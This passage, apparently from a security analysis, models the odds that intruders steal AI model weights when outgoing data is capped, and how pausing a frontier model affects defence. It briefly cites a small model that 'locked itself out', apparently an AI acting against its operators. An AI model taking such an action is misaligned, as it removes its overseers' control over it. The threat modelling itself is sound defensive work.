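A physical limit on outgoing data slows even a fast intruder. Suppose AI makes the first two stages ten times faster, but copying the weights still takes 200 days, as in the earlier example of 1 GB a day. That rules out a theft within 90 days. Over a year, the chance of theft is 57%, because 393-day discovery is too slow to catch most intruders during the copying. If the developer also finds intruders ten times faster, the chance falls to about 0.4%, however long the pause lasts. With the same faster discovery but no limit on outgoing data, it would be 45%. This assumes that the intruder can't get around the limit, and that AI doesn't find a way to make a much smaller copy useful.

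The effect also depends on the kind of pause. A developer that stops using its best model altogether can't use it to check alerts or look for flaws, while the spies keep whatever AI they have. The developer could make an exception for its security team, but then the weights would have to stay online. It could also take the best model offline and defend itself with an older one. That may be enough for finding flaws, which older models already do well, but the small model that locked itself out is a reason to test an older model thoroughly before trusting it to deal with an intruder.
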